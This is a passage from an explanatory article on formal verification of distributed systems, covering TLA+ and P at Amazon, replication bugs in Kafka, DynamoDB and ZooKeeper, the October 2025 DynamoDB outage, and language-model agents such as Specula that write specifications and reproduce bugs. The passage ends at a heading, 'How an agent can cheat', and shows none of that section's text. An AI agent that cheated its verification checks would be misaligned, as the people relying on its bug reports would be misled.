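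The engineers then state the properties to check. A safety property for a storage service might be that all committed data is present and correct at all times. Newcombe and colleagues found it less error-prone to start by asking "what needs to go right?" than to list everything that might go wrong, because people listing failures almost always stop well before they reach the very rare combinations of events.

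TLA+ properties must hold for every execution. Lamport notes that TLA+ cannot express a claim such as "99% of executions end correctly". TLC can therefore show that a design can lose data, but it cannot estimate how often it will.

Many of Amazon's engineers preferred to write in PlusCal, a companion language that looks more like ordinary code and is automatically translated into TLA+. The author places labels in the PlusCal code, and everything between one label and the next happens as a single step. For the two bank clients, one label before the read and another before the write would let TLC find the lost update. With a single label for both, no other client could act between the read and the write, so TLC would miss the bug. Ordinary design documents often don't specify which operations happen as a single step.

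### A committed write that disappears

Amazon has not published the specifications of its production systems, so the following example comes from Apache Kafka, an open-source system for storing and passing on messages. It simplifies a flaw that Kafka's developers documented in its replication protocol.

Two servers keep copies of a list of writes, called a log. One server is the leader and takes writes from clients, and the other follows. Each server also keeps a mark, which is the number of writes that it knows to be committed. The rules are:

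- The leader adds each new write to its log, and the follower copies it.
- Once the leader learns that the follower has the write, it advances its own mark and tells the client that the write is safe.
- The follower advances its mark later, when it next hears from the leader.
- A follower that restarts discards everything past its mark and copies the leader's log again.
- If the leader crashes, the follower takes over.

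In TLA+, the restart rule could look like this:

```
Restart(s) ==
    /\ s # leader
    /\ log' = [log EXCEPT ![s] = SubSeq(log[s], 1, mark[s])]
    /\ UNCHANGED <<mark, leader, promised>>
```

The sign `/\` means "and", `#` means "does not equal", and a prime marks a variable's value in the next state. The formula describes a step in which server s, which is not the leader, cuts off its log at its mark and nothing else changes. The variable `promised` holds the writes that clients believe are safe. The invariant is that every write in `promised` is in the current leader's log.

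Discarding the extra writes looks cautious. The leader may never have committed them, and the follower can always fetch them again. But TLC would find a violation in five steps:

| Step | A's log and mark | B's log and mark | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty, 0 | empty, 0 | B |
| 1. B accepts write w | empty, 0 | w, 0 | B |
| 2. A copies w | w, 0 | w, 0 | B |
| 3. B learns that A has w and tells the client that w is safe | w, 0 | w, 1 | B |
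| 4. A restarts and discards w | empty, 0 | w, 1 | B |
| 5. B crashes and A takes over | empty, 0 | down | A |

The client's write is now missing from the leader. When B returns, it won't restore the write, because it will be a follower and have to match A's log. No more than one server was ever down at a time, and two copies should protect against that kind of failure.

A test would probably miss this, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each server crashes at random once a month and a restarted follower needs one second to catch up. The leader would then crash during that second in about one of every 2.6 million restarts. A company with 10,000 such pairs of servers would lose data this way about once in 22 years, and one with a million pairs would lose it four or five times a year. The real risk could be much higher, because a power fault can bring down both servers in quick succession.

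To repair this, Kafka numbered each period of leadership and recorded that number with every message. A restarted follower now asks the leader where its latest period ends and discards only what the leader's log does not contain. In the example, A would keep w. Apache Kafka's *Fix log divergence between leader and follower after fast leader fail over* describes another case in which the logs could still diverge. Jason Gustafson later modelled the protocol in TLA+ and found four cases that nobody had understood and that could have lost data. According to *Industrial Use of TLA+*, he told Lamport that his first attempt to fix them contained a subtle bug.

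The developers of Google's Chubby, a service that uses Paxos, also made a mistake in crash recovery. In their published method, a server whose disk had lost everything would copy another server's state and wait for one decision before taking part again. *Vive la Différence* (2013), a comparison of replication protocols, points out that this breaks the invariant that a server's round number never decreases. A server that copies an older state can go back to a lower number, after which the servers may disagree. Chubby's developers confirmed the flaw.

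### DynamoDB and the 35-step bug

Amazon launched DynamoDB in January 2012. It keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres and offers strong consistency, which means a reader can always get the latest committed value. Rath had checked its replication thoroughly before he turned to TLA+. He ran the production code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He and his colleagues also ran the system for long periods on real hardware under many different workloads. To check the design, he wrote detailed informal proofs, which exposed several bugs in early versions.

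Rath then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. TLC ran on a cluster of ten AWS cloud servers, each with eight cores and 23 gigabytes of memory. He began with a small, complicated part of the algorithm, and TLC found nothing wrong with it. When he moved on to the broader fault-tolerant algorithm, TLC found that DynamoDB could lose data if a particular sequence of failures and recovery steps interleaved with other processing.

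The shortest trace that led to this bug had 35 steps, each a high-level event rather than a line of code. If a random test chose between two equally likely events at each step, it would follow a given sequence of 35 about once in 34 billion runs. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because many orderings probably lead to the same loss, but a real system also has far more than two possible events at most moments. Newcombe and colleagues add that such bugs can't be dismissed as improbable, because AWS had already seen many combinations of events at least as complicated.

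TLC later found two more bugs, both serious, which the paper places in "other algorithms", though its summary table counts all three under DynamoDB's replication and group-membership system. Rath fixed them all and ran the checker again on the corrected designs. In his comment on Hamilton's post, he called the bugs fundamental flaws in the algorithms but said they were very easy to fix because the traces made each problem clear.

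Rath thought the specifications had taken less time than his informal proofs and were more reliable. He said he would have used TLA+ from the start if he had known about it. After the launch, he extended the existing specification to cover a feature for moving data between data centres. TLC found a subtle bug in the first design of the feature, before it could reach customers.

TLC checked only a finite configuration, and an error may appear only in a larger one, as in Sun's S3.mp. Newcombe and colleagues say the instance they checked for the small part was large enough to give "very high confidence", but they don't publish the number of servers or states, so outsiders can't judge how much confidence to place in the DynamoDB runs.

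### S3 and the repair that failed

Newcombe had trouble interesting his colleagues at first because they had almost no spare time. The work on DynamoDB gave him an example to show them. He called his presentation "Debugging Designs" and described TLA+ as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code", avoiding words such as "formal" and "proof" that would have put engineers off.

A team working on S3 asked for help immediately afterwards. It had documented a new fault-tolerant network algorithm in many large and complicated diagrams, and was considering writing a Java program to try every possible execution, in effect a model checker for a single design. Fan Zhang instead wrote two versions of a specification over a couple of weeks. TLC found two subtle bugs, and she used it to check the repairs. She also tried out new features and optimisations on the model, and TLC quickly showed that some would have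 introduced more bugs.

Bogdan Munteanu first tried TLA+ on an S3 algorithm that was known to have a bug. The bug had passed through several design and code reviews and was found only after months of testing. Munteanu spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the specification, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. The comparison is slightly biased in TLC's favor, because Munteanu already knew the bug existed and could make sure his model included the relevant details.

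The team had already designed and reviewed a repair, so Munteanu added it to the specification. TLC found that the same problem could still occur through a different sequence of events. The repair prevented the sequence the reviewers knew about but didn't remove the cause, which is an easy mistake to make after observing only one failure. The team then proposed a stronger repair, which passed.

Michael Deardeuff used TLA+ to find a critical bug in another of AWS's most important new algorithms, then devised and checked a fix. Newcombe independently specified the same algorithm in a quite different style, and TLC found the same bug in his version. This suggests that the result did not depend on one person's way of modelling, though the comparison involved only two engineers, and Newcombe was the company's most experienced TLA+ user.

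Newcombe and colleagues summarise some of the more complex systems as follows:

| System | Component | Length of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Fault-tolerant network algorithm | 804 lines of PlusCal | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 lines of PlusCal | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed repair |
| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 lines of TLA+ | 3 bugs, some needing traces of 35 steps |
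| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102 lines of PlusCal | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 lines of PlusCal | More confidence, but missed a liveness bug |
| Internal lock manager | Fault-tolerant replication and reconfiguration | 318 lines of TLA+ | 1 bug, and a check of an aggressive optimisation |

In total, Amazon found ten bugs in its original designs with about 3,000 lines of specification, while the 1,800 lines written for the Alpha 21364 had led to only two. Amazon's designs may have contained more bugs. It may also have helped that the engineers who wrote the specifications had often designed the systems or worked closely with the people who had, as Akhiani and colleagues had recommended.

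Engineers also used the models to decide whether they could safely remove a lock or relax the order of messages, changes they would not have risked without the models. Writing specifications of a colleague's replication system helped Newcombe understand it well enough to propose a change that made writes much faster. By the 2014 paper, seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. Lamport writes in *Abridged Version of Amazon Paper* that the number of systems had grown to 14 when the journal version appeared in April 2015.

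### Whether other methods would have found the bugs

The journal version, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, lists as its first key insight that formal methods find design bugs that no other technique known to the engineers can find. This is the engineers' judgement, as no second team spent the same weeks on more testing or review for comparison. Intel relied on the same kind of judgement when it listed about 20 bugs that only its proofs would have caught.

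The DynamoDB bug supports the claim best. Design reviews, code reviews, fault injection, stress tests and the designer's own proofs had all missed it, and Rath was convinced that more of the same would not have found it. Tools that searched the running code of distributed systems already existed, but *SAMC* (Leesatapornwongsa, Hao and colleagues, 2014) reports that state explosion kept them from exercising more than a few failures. They were therefore poorly suited to finding a bug that needed a sequence of failures and recoveries.

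Munteanu's first bug counts against the strongest form of the claim, because testing did find it, although slowly. The Java program that the S3 team planned also weakens the claim, because it might well have found the two bugs in the network algorithm. The evidence supports the view that exhaustive search of a small model finds bugs that reviews and tests miss, but it doesn't show that the search has to use TLA+.

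The paper is also open to selection bias, because the engineers who found TLA+ useful were the ones who wrote it. Their claim that beginners got useful results in two to three weeks has the same weakness, and Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023), in *TLA+ at AWS*, put "survival bias?" next to a similar claim about quick learning. To their credit, Newcombe and colleagues did report one specification that found only ambiguities in the documentation, not bugs, and another that missed a bug.

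Reports that Lamport collected from other companies make the claim more believable, especially two in which the people involved were not expecting a bug or had reason to deny it. A team at Microsoft's cloud service specified a data structure purely to practise PlusCal, and TLC found a safety violation even though the data structure had already been through careful review and many days of stress tests. Earlier, Chuck Thacker of Microsoft and an intern had modelled the memory protocol of the Xbox 360 and reported a bug to IBM, which was supplying the chips. IBM replied that the bug could not happen, but a couple of weeks later it conceded that the bug was real and that its own tests would not have found it.

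Amazon has not said whether DynamoDB's 35-step sequence ever occurred outside the model, but a bug in the search engine Elasticsearch did. David Turner found that bug with a TLA+ model in March 2018, before any user had run into it, and the developers fixed it in the next version. Someone still running the older version later reported a strange failure whose cause exactly matched the one in the model.

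### What the models left out

The engineers missed the lock manager's liveness bug because they had not checked liveness. Lamport advises beginners to start without fairness conditions, arguing that systems that do something wrong are more common and harder to debug than systems that fail to do something. That advice is sensible for a first specification, but a lock that nobody can ever obtain is also a serious fault in a lock manager.

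Newcombe and colleagues had no way to model a different kind of failure, in which a system slows down and then keeps itself slow. A server pauses briefly, perhaps to clear unused memory. Its clients stop waiting and send their requests again, which adds to the load and slows the server further. Every request may eventually get an answer, so the system violates neither its safety nor its liveness properties, but customers can't use it. TLA+ can express a maximum response time, but that property would have been unrealistic because Amazon's disks, networks and operating systems didn't guarantee one.

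Engineers most often asked how they could know that the code correctly implemented the verified design. Newcombe and colleagues answered "we do not know" in the journal article. They knew of no tool that could check code against a specification, or generate the code from it, for distributed systems as large as Amazon's.

Newcombe and colleagues argue that specifying a design still helps the code. If the design is wrong, faithful code will be wrong too, and programmers concentrating on the code are unlikely to notice. Writing a specification also forces engineers to find an invariant strong enough to explain why the system works, and they can turn parts of it into assertions that run in production. These assertions check the real system, but only in the states it reaches, and they may fire too late to save the data. Compaq's engineers had used TLC's traces to drive tests of the Alpha 21364.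 Newcombe and colleagues thought this approach promising but had not yet tried it on software.

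## Amazon after 2015: from designs to running code

By 2023, a search of Amazon's code had found more than 100 TLA+ models, according to Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche. They wrote that an engineer with a hard concurrency problem typically learns TLA+, writes a model, fixes the protocol and moves on. The code then keeps changing, but the model is not updated. They listed this as a weakness of TLA+, which does little to prevent the code from diverging from the model or to check that the two agree. Much of Amazon's later work addressed this problem, and some of it aimed to make models easier to write.

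### P and S3's move to strong consistency

As TLA+ spread beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to learn it. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, a survey of the company's methods, attributes this to the language resembling mathematics rather than ordinary code. This supports the suspicion that the quick learners described in the 2014 paper were not typical.

Amazon therefore turned to P, a language that Desai and colleagues had published in 2013 and that Amazon has developed since 2019. A P program describes a system as state machines that send each other messages. For each state, the engineer writes what the machine does when a given message arrives. It may change its data, send messages, or move to another state. In the bank example, one machine would hold the balance and answer requests to read or write it. Each client would be another machine that sends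 a read request, waits for the answer, sends a write request and stops. The checker decides which machine acts next and tries different orders. Amazon's programmers mostly build services that exchange messages, so this way of describing a system was familiar to them.

The best-known use of P was on S3. Until 2020, a program that replaced a file in S3 and immediately read it back could get the old version. To guarantee the new one, Amazon had to change the protocols of S3's index, which looks up information about each stored object. The team modelled the new design in P and removed "several" design bugs early in development. It also used the checker to approve optimisations that would otherwise have been too risky. The survey gives much less detail about the bugs than the 2014 paper on TLA+. It doesn't give their number or describe any of them, so outsiders can't judge whether tests would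 have caught them.

P has not replaced TLA+. Engineers modelled a protocol for Amazon's Aurora database in both languages and found a way to commit a transaction across several servers in 1.5 network round trips instead of two. Brooker (2024), in *Fifteen Years of TLA+*, lists Aurora, DynamoDB, Lambda and EBS among the services where engineers still use TLA+. He also quotes a paper on which he was the lead author, which says that TLA+ had perhaps been most useful as a precise way of documenting protocols.

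### Checking the logs

Newcombe and colleagues could not say whether Amazon's code implemented the designs they had checked. Testing whether running code matches a model is called conformance checking. In 2023 Amazon's P team built a tool for this, called PObserve. Servers write structured logs of what they do, in tests or in production, and PObserve later checks whether the P specification allows the recorded sequence of events.

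Suppose the log of the bank account shows that A read 100, B read 100, A wrote 110 and B wrote 120. If the specification requires every write to add a deposit to the current balance, it allows the first three events but not the fourth. A check on individual values would have missed the error because a balance of 120 looks reasonable. Logs from several servers can also be combined, whereas an assertion in the code can normally access only one server's memory.

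PObserve is still a form of testing. It has the same limits as assertions in production code and can use only the events that engineers chose to log. Its main advantage is that engineers can use the same specification to check the design and then the code.

### ShardStore

ShardStore is the program that stores customers' data on the disks of S3's servers. Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, describe how they checked it while Amazon was gradually introducing it. It already held hundreds of petabytes, and its 44,048 lines of Rust code were changing constantly. They considered a full proof impractical, so they chose methods that could miss bugs but that ordinary engineers could run and maintain.

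For each ShardStore component, the team wrote a reference model, a much simpler program that should give the same answers. The real index is a layered structure on disk that background tasks constantly merge and move, while its reference model is a hash table in memory. The reference models totaled 450 lines.

The team first wrote models in specialised languages such as Alloy, but switched to Rust after discussing who would maintain them. The models also replace real components in unit tests, so engineers who add a feature often have to update the model to get their own tests to work. This helps keep the models consistent with the code.

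The team used property-based testing to compare a component with its model. The test generates a random sequence of operations, such as storing a value, reading it, reclaiming disk space and rebooting. It applies each operation to both the component and the model, and checks that they still hold the same data. Amazon ran tens of millions of these sequences before each release. Random keys would rarely match stored ones, so the tests favour reading keys they have already written. They also favour sizes close to that of a disk page, where bugs are common. Imitating real customer traffic patterns brought no benefit.

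When a sequence fails, the tool removes operations and shrinks numbers as long as the failure persists. It cut one sequence from 61 operations, including nine crashes and 14 writes totalling 226 kilobytes, to six operations, including one crash and two writes totalling two bytes. The result is short enough to read, though unlike TLC's traces, it isn't guaranteed to be the shortest possible.

Crashes require a looser comparison, because a crash may legitimately lose data that has not reached the disk. Each write in ShardStore returns an object that reports whether the data is safely stored. The tests crash the program at random points and check that every write reported as safe is still readable. They also check that every write is reported as safe after an orderly shutdown. Without the second check, a program that never reported anything as safe would pass.

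One of the crash bugs required an unlikely coincidence. ShardStore stores data in chunks, each of which starts with a fixed two-byte marker and a random identifier and ends with the same identifier.

1. A chunk fills one disk page, and the last two bytes of its closing identifier spill onto the next page.
2. A crash destroys the second page but not the first.
3. After restarting, ShardStore writes a new chunk at the start of the second page. The new chunk's marker now occupies the place of the two missing bytes.
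4. A background task scans the area to reclaim space. Normally it would find that the first chunk's identifiers don't match, skip that chunk and read the second.
5. If the missing bytes happened to be the same as the marker, the first chunk looks intact. The task jumps to its apparent end, which is already inside the second chunk, and never finds the second chunk's beginning.
6. The task clears the area, and the second chunk is lost even though ShardStore had reported it as safe.

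A random identifier ends in the right two bytes once in 65,536 times. A reviewer would be unlikely to think of this case, but it would come up about 150 times in ten million random trials. To trigger the bug, the chunk must also have the right length and the crash must destroy the right page, which is why the preference for sizes close to a page matters. The developer found the bug on their own machine before submitting the code for review.

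These tests run one operation at a time. To check several threads at once, the team used stateless model checking, in which a tool runs the real code repeatedly and controls which thread takes each step, without storing the states it has visited. One tool, Loom, tries every order of steps, but it can handle only small pieces of code. Tests of the whole ShardStore system involve tens of thousands of steps, and the largest over a million. The team built Shuttle for these tests, and it chooses orders at random.

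Loom found a race between two background threads. One wrote a new piece of the index to disk, but before it could record the piece's location, the other began reclaiming space in that area, found that nothing pointed to the new piece, and discarded it. The first thread then recorded the location of data that no longer existed.

Bornholt and colleagues report 16 issues that these checks kept out of production:

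| Kind of issue | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong behaviour without crashes or concurrency | 5 | Data could disappear if a disk left service and later returned |
| Wrong state after a crash | 5 | The coincidence of identifier and marker |
| Concurrency | 6 | Threads could deadlock when memory buffers ran out |

Judging by their descriptions, two of the 16 bugs were in the reference models rather than in ShardStore. Most of the others could have lost or corrupted data on a server. S3 keeps copies on several servers, so customers would not have lost data to a crash bug on one of them, but rebuilding the lost copies would have put a heavy load on the network.

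Two specialists worked on the checks for nine months and a third for three, or 21 person-months. The models and tests came to about 8,900 lines, a fifth the size of the program, whereas fully verified storage systems had needed three to ten times as much proof as code. By 2021, engineers with no background in formal methods had been the last to edit 18% of the lines in the models and tests.

The checks missed one bug that they should have caught. An engineer had added a cache, and all the tests made it so large that they rarely ran the code for handling data missing from it. A later change introduced a bug in that code, which a human reviewer spotted. Once the team made the cache smaller, the tests found the bug as well. The team also had no good automatic way to check crashes that happen while several threads are running, or to tell a space leak from a full disk.

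### Simulation and proof

ShardStore's tests cover a single server. For systems of many servers, Amazon also uses deterministic simulation, which runs the real code for all of them in a single thread. The simulator controls everything that normally varies from run to run, including the order of threads, the timing and the delivery of messages. An engineer can specify an order that caused trouble before, have the simulator choose orders at random, or in small cases try them all. Engineers can repeat any failure exactly. Rath had run DynamoDB's code on a simulated network before 2012 and still missed his design bug, so simulation does not replace checking the design, but it does make failures easier to test. This matters because *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* cites a 2014 study which found that 92% of the catastrophic failures in the distributed systems it examined began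 with code that mishandled a nonfatal error.

Amazon used formal proof for a few security-critical components. Cedar is a language for stating who may do what with a customer's data. Its developers wrote one implementation in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and proved that it had certain security properties. They then used it as a reference for testing the faster Rust version that customers use. In Firecracker, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart, engineers used a tool called Kani to prove properties of the Rust code itself.

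### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, programs in Amazon's Northern Virginia region became unable to connect to DynamoDB. The database was working, but programs find it through DNS, which turns a service's name into the numerical addresses of its machines. DNS was returning an empty list for the database's main name in that region.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces this to a race condition in the software that managed DynamoDB's DNS records. One component, the Planner, regularly produced a plan that listed the machines to use and each one's share of the traffic. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, applied the plans. They ran in separate data-centre zones so that the failure of one zone would not stop updates. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, later gave more detail in a conference talk, and Kazuya posted an automatic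 transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Howard made up the plan numbers below for illustration.

1. One Enactor takes plan 110, checks that it is newer than the plan in force, and starts applying it to DynamoDB's various names.
2. Each name has a lock, and this Enactor repeatedly fails to get one. It backs off after each failure and falls further behind.
3. The Planner keeps producing plans. A second Enactor takes plan 145 and quickly applies it everywhere.
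4. The second Enactor starts its clean-up, which deletes plans many generations older than the one it has just applied.
5. The first Enactor finally gets the lock and points the region's main name to plan 110. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, so nothing stops it from overwriting the newer plan.
6. The clean-up deletes plan 110, and every address behind the name disappears.

The designers had considered that an old plan might briefly replace a newer one, which would normally be harmless because the next update would correct it. The clean-up was also harmless as long as it deleted only unused plans. ShardStore's two background threads had failed in much the same way, when one deleted something that the other was just starting to use.

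A further safety feature prevented the system from repairing itself. With each update, the Enactors also saved the active plan in a rollback record, and the update and the save had to succeed or fail together. Now there was no active plan to save, so every update failed until engineers restored the records by hand. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) observes that the extra Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record were all meant to make the system more reliable.

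Outsiders soon reproduced the race. In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) modelled one Planner and two Enactors for the model checker SPIN. He required that the active plan never be deleted, and SPIN found a counterexample. When he checked a closely related property, SPIN stored 23,201 states and followed 34,440 transitions before reaching a violation. Younas gives no run time, but this is a very small search. At the 250 states a second that Murphi processed on SCI in the 1990s, it would have taken about a minute and a half.

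*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a model that began as a machine translation of Younas's. The translation treated all of an Enactor's work as one step, so the race could not occur. It reappeared once the Enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in three separate steps. Similarly, the placement of labels in a PlusCal model of the bank account determines whether the model can lose a deposit. A model checker can find this race easily if the model divides the work in the right places. Both modellers already knew where to look for it, as Younas acknowledges about his own work.

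According to Howard, Amazon had no formal model of this system before the outage, although it had many for other parts of DynamoDB. Before that was public, Felipe (2025) warned in *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage* against assuming that everything in DynamoDB had been checked with TLA+. To model this system, someone would first have had to suspect that races mattered in a set of DNS records that few processes ever changed. Howard now calls such systems consensus algorithms in disguise.

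After the outage, Howard's team built a TLA+ model from old design documents and code comments, with help from Amazon's AI assistant. The original design turned out to be correct, but over the years the code had departed from it in what Howard called "little details", some of which had created the race. He concluded that a model written at the beginning would not necessarily have helped. Surfing Complexity says that such a model would not have caught the bug, because the bug did not exist yet.

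That is true of a model that nobody updated. An up-to-date model, or a regular comparison of the code with the original design, might or might not have exposed the race, depending on which details had changed and whether engineers would have put them in the model. Howard's team compared the model with the code that was running that day. Some of the differences were deliberate simplifications, such as a fixed list of plans in place of an endless supply, and the team had to separate these from the ones that mattered. It had a fix by 22 October and had deployed it worldwide by 28 October.

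### Overload that outlasts its cause

DynamoDB was reachable again by 2:40 in the morning, less than three hours after the outage began, but other services had problems until the afternoon. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, has managers that must hold a current lease on each physical server before they can start anything new on it. Leases expired while DynamoDB was down, and when it came back, the managers tried to renew so many at once that renewals timed out before finishing. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it. They eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the managers to empty their queues, and all the leases were restored by 5:28.

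Newcombe and colleagues had been unable to model this kind of slowdown. In 2021, Bronson and colleagues named it a metastable failure, in which a brief disturbance puts a system into a bad state that persists after the disturbance ends.

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and customers make 700. A client that gets no answer within a second retries up to twice. If the server pauses for two seconds, so much work piles up that clients have given up on each request by the time the server reaches it. Every customer request now turns into three, so 2,100 arrive each second and the queue keeps growing. The server spends all its time producing correct answers that nobody is waiting for. Reducing demand to 400 doesn't help, because that still produces 1,200 requests a second. The queue starts to shrink only when demand falls below about 333, although the server easily handled 700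 before the pause.

To study such behaviour, Amazon increasingly uses discrete-event simulation. The program keeps a list of future events in time order, such as a request arriving or a timeout ending. It processes the earliest event, adds any events that follow from it, and jumps to the next. Delays and failures occur at random with chosen probabilities, so many runs give an estimate of how often the system collapses or how long customers wait. Some simulations are purpose-built, while others add probabilities to existing TLA+ or P models to estimate figures such as the share of requests that finish within a given time.

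The estimates are only as accurate as the chosen probabilities. In the example, a simulation in which the server never pauses for more than half a second would show no collapse, because every client would get its answer before the timeout.

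## Language-model agents that write the specifications

Amazon's engineers could often model a new design in a few weeks. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *SysMoBench* that modelling existing code closely enough to find bugs in it takes months to years of expert work, and the code keeps changing in the meantime. Researchers have recently tried giving this work to agents, which are language models that can read files, run programs and act on the results.

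### ZooKeeper at several levels of detail

ZooKeeper is an open-source service that other distributed systems use to store shared settings and agree on which server is in charge. It keeps copies of its data on several servers, one of which is the leader. In *Leveraging TLA+ Specifications to Improve the Reliability of the ZooKeeper Coordination Service* (2023), Ouyang, Huang and colleagues wrote one TLA+ specification of ZooKeeper's published protocol, another based on the source code, and a more detailed one for testing how followers catch up with the leader. ZooKeeper's developers advised them to keep an action in a specification only if it revealed something important about the protocol.

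To test whether their invariants could detect a bug, they introduced an error that let half of the servers count as a majority. TLC found violations with two or four servers but none with three or five, as expected, because half of an odd number, rounded up, is a majority.

The specification based on the source code was too large to check fully, even though it left out important details such as several threads running on one server. With three servers, three transactions, and up to three crashes and three network failures, TLC had not finished after ten days. In *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification*, Ouyang, Huang and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems by varying the level of detail within a single model.

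They simplified the parts they were not checking. The earlier specification used eight actions to elect and prepare a leader, and they replaced these with one action that picks a leader supported by a majority. They could drop only variables that did not affect the other parts, directly or indirectly. For example, they could drop a server's current vote but had to keep its role as leader or follower.

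In the part they were checking, they split actions wherever the code could stop halfway. According to the protocol, a follower that accepts a new leader updates two things in one indivisible step: its epoch, which is the number of the current period of leadership, and its log of transactions. The code updated the epoch first and the log afterwards. TLC needed 17 seconds to find that this could lose data:

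1. A follower records the new epoch, then crashes before saving the transactions that go with it.
2. After two more crashes on other servers, the follower stands for election.
3. ZooKeeper compares the candidates' epochs first, so the follower can win although its log is out of date.
4. As leader, it makes the others cut their logs to match its own, which deletes committed transactions.

This trace had 21 steps. The project found six serious bugs, four of them new, and TLC took less than two minutes to find each one. Finding five of the six required the finer detail. Simplifying the election was just as important. The simplified model reached its first violation in 11 seconds, while a model that kept all the election's actions took over eight and a half hours.

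TLC also found violations in four proposed repairs, each within five minutes, much as it had found one in the first repair to S3. The final repair makes the follower save its log before its epoch. Each new level of detail took 8 to 40 hours to write, but the earlier specifications already existed and, unlike most projects, this one had an author who knew both ZooKeeper's code and TLA+ well.

### From source code to a failing test

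Specula automates this kind of work. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, a team that includes several of the ZooKeeper researchers, built it on existing coding agents, by default Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A user gives it a project's source code, and it goes through five stages without further help:

1. The agents infer invariants from the code, comments, tests, reported issues and revision history, and must cite evidence for each one.
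2. They write a reference model in TLA+, then derive smaller models for particular scenarios, such as a server that answers a read after losing the leadership. The smaller models disable irrelevant actions or merge several into one.
3. They add logging to the real program, run it, and have TLC check whether the model allows each recorded trace. If it doesn't, they repair the model or the logging.
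4. TLC searches the scenario models for violations of the invariants, first breadth-first and then along long random paths.
5. For each violation, the agents write a test that forces the real program through the same events, often by inserting delays. If the program does not misbehave, they go back and revise the model or the invariant.

The third stage resembles Amazon's PObserve, except that agents write both the specification and the logging.

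Revision history is useful because real systems often depart from the protocols they implement. Raft, a widely used protocol for keeping identical logs on several servers, requires a majority to have an entry on disk before the entry counts as committed. MongoDB, a database with a similar protocol, has an option to report an entry as committed once a majority has it in memory. Specula found the change that introduced this option and inferred a weaker invariant, that a server never reports an entry as committed before the entry is in its own log.

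The database ScyllaDB also uses Raft, and its code shows how the parts of a specification fit together. When a follower receives a message from the leader, it adds any new entries to its log and updates its commit index, the number of entries that it knows to be committed. In simplified form, the code, Specula's model of it and the invariant are:

```
CODE (C++)
  last = msg.prev;
  if (msg.has_entries()) last = log.append(msg.entries);
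  advance_commit(min(msg.leader_commit, last));

MODEL (TLA+)
  LET last == msg.prev + Len(msg.entries)
  IN  commit' = [commit EXCEPT ![s] =
                   Max(@, Min(msg.leaderCommit, last))]

INVARIANT (TLA+)
  \A s, t \in Server : \A i \in 1..commit[t] :
    (role[s] = "leader" /\ term[s] >= TermAt(t, i))
      => TermAt(s, i) = TermAt(t, i)
```

`Max` keeps the commit index from moving backwards, a rule the code enforces in `advance_commit`. `Min` limits the index to entries that the message has confirmed. If the leader has committed five entries but its message covers only the first three, the follower may still have different entries from an earlier leader in places four and five. It must therefore commit only three.

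The invariant requires every committed entry on any server to match the log of every leader that is not out of date. Raft calls a period of leadership a term, and two entries with the same position and term are identical. Without the `min`, the follower could commit its two leftover entries, and TLC would report a violation.

Specula found a bug in a different part of ScyllaDB, the code that changes which servers may vote. During a change, a read had to wait for answers from both the old and new sets of voters. ScyllaDB sent the request only to the new set, so the read could stall. The agents had singled out this code because developers had repaired it several times in inconsistent ways.

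### What Specula found

Cheng and colleagues ran Specula on 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. Specula reproduced all 249 in the real code. The team reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24 when the paper appeared.

Reproducing a bug in the code is much better evidence than finding a violation in a model, but developers may still disagree that the behaviour is wrong. Four projects account for 46 of the 68 confirmations, and one of these projects, Autobahn, is research software. MongoDB's developers had not confirmed any of the 15 bugs in their database.

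TLC found 200 of the bugs, and the agents noticed the other 49 while reading and modelling the code. The median trace had nine steps, compared with 35 for DynamoDB's bug, presumably in part because the scenario models merge steps.

One of the confirmed bugs had been in libgomp since 2021. This library, part of the GCC compiler, lets a program divide its work among threads. It provides barriers, points where each thread must wait until all the others have arrived and all outstanding tasks are complete. The bug involves a detached task, which counts as complete only when another thread signals that it is.

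1. All the threads in a team reach the barrier, find nothing they can do, and go to sleep.
2. A thread outside the team signals that the detached task is complete.
3. The library wakes one of the sleeping threads to deal with the remaining work.
4. On this path, the library omits a call that sets a flag meaning "tasks are pending".
5. The thread checks the flag, sees no work, and goes back to sleep. Nothing wakes it again, so the program hangs.

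The more common wake-up, when the program creates a new task, sets the flag correctly. The bug therefore appears only if the signal arrives when every thread in the team is asleep. Specula delayed the outside thread to make this happen every time. The run took about six hours of computing and an hour and a half of human review. Specula also found a bug in a faster barrier that the developers had not yet merged.

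To see how much Specula's procedure added, the team gave five systems to the same language model without it:

| Method | Bugs | False reports | Average cost per run, by system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 2 | 5 | $2–$6 |
| Agent with the official TLA+ tools | 3 | 2 | $3–$16 |
| Specula | 62 | 0 | $29–$168 |

The official tools barely helped, probably because they can check a model but don't compare it with the program. Specula cost between 5 and 37 times as much as the plain agent, and the team did not run the plain agent repeatedly to match that budget, so some of the difference may come from Specula's larger budget.

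Across all 48 systems, a check cost between $19 and $168, with a median of $57, and took between 1.4 and 9.9 hours. Even the most expensive check cost far less than months of an expert's time.

### How an agent can cheat

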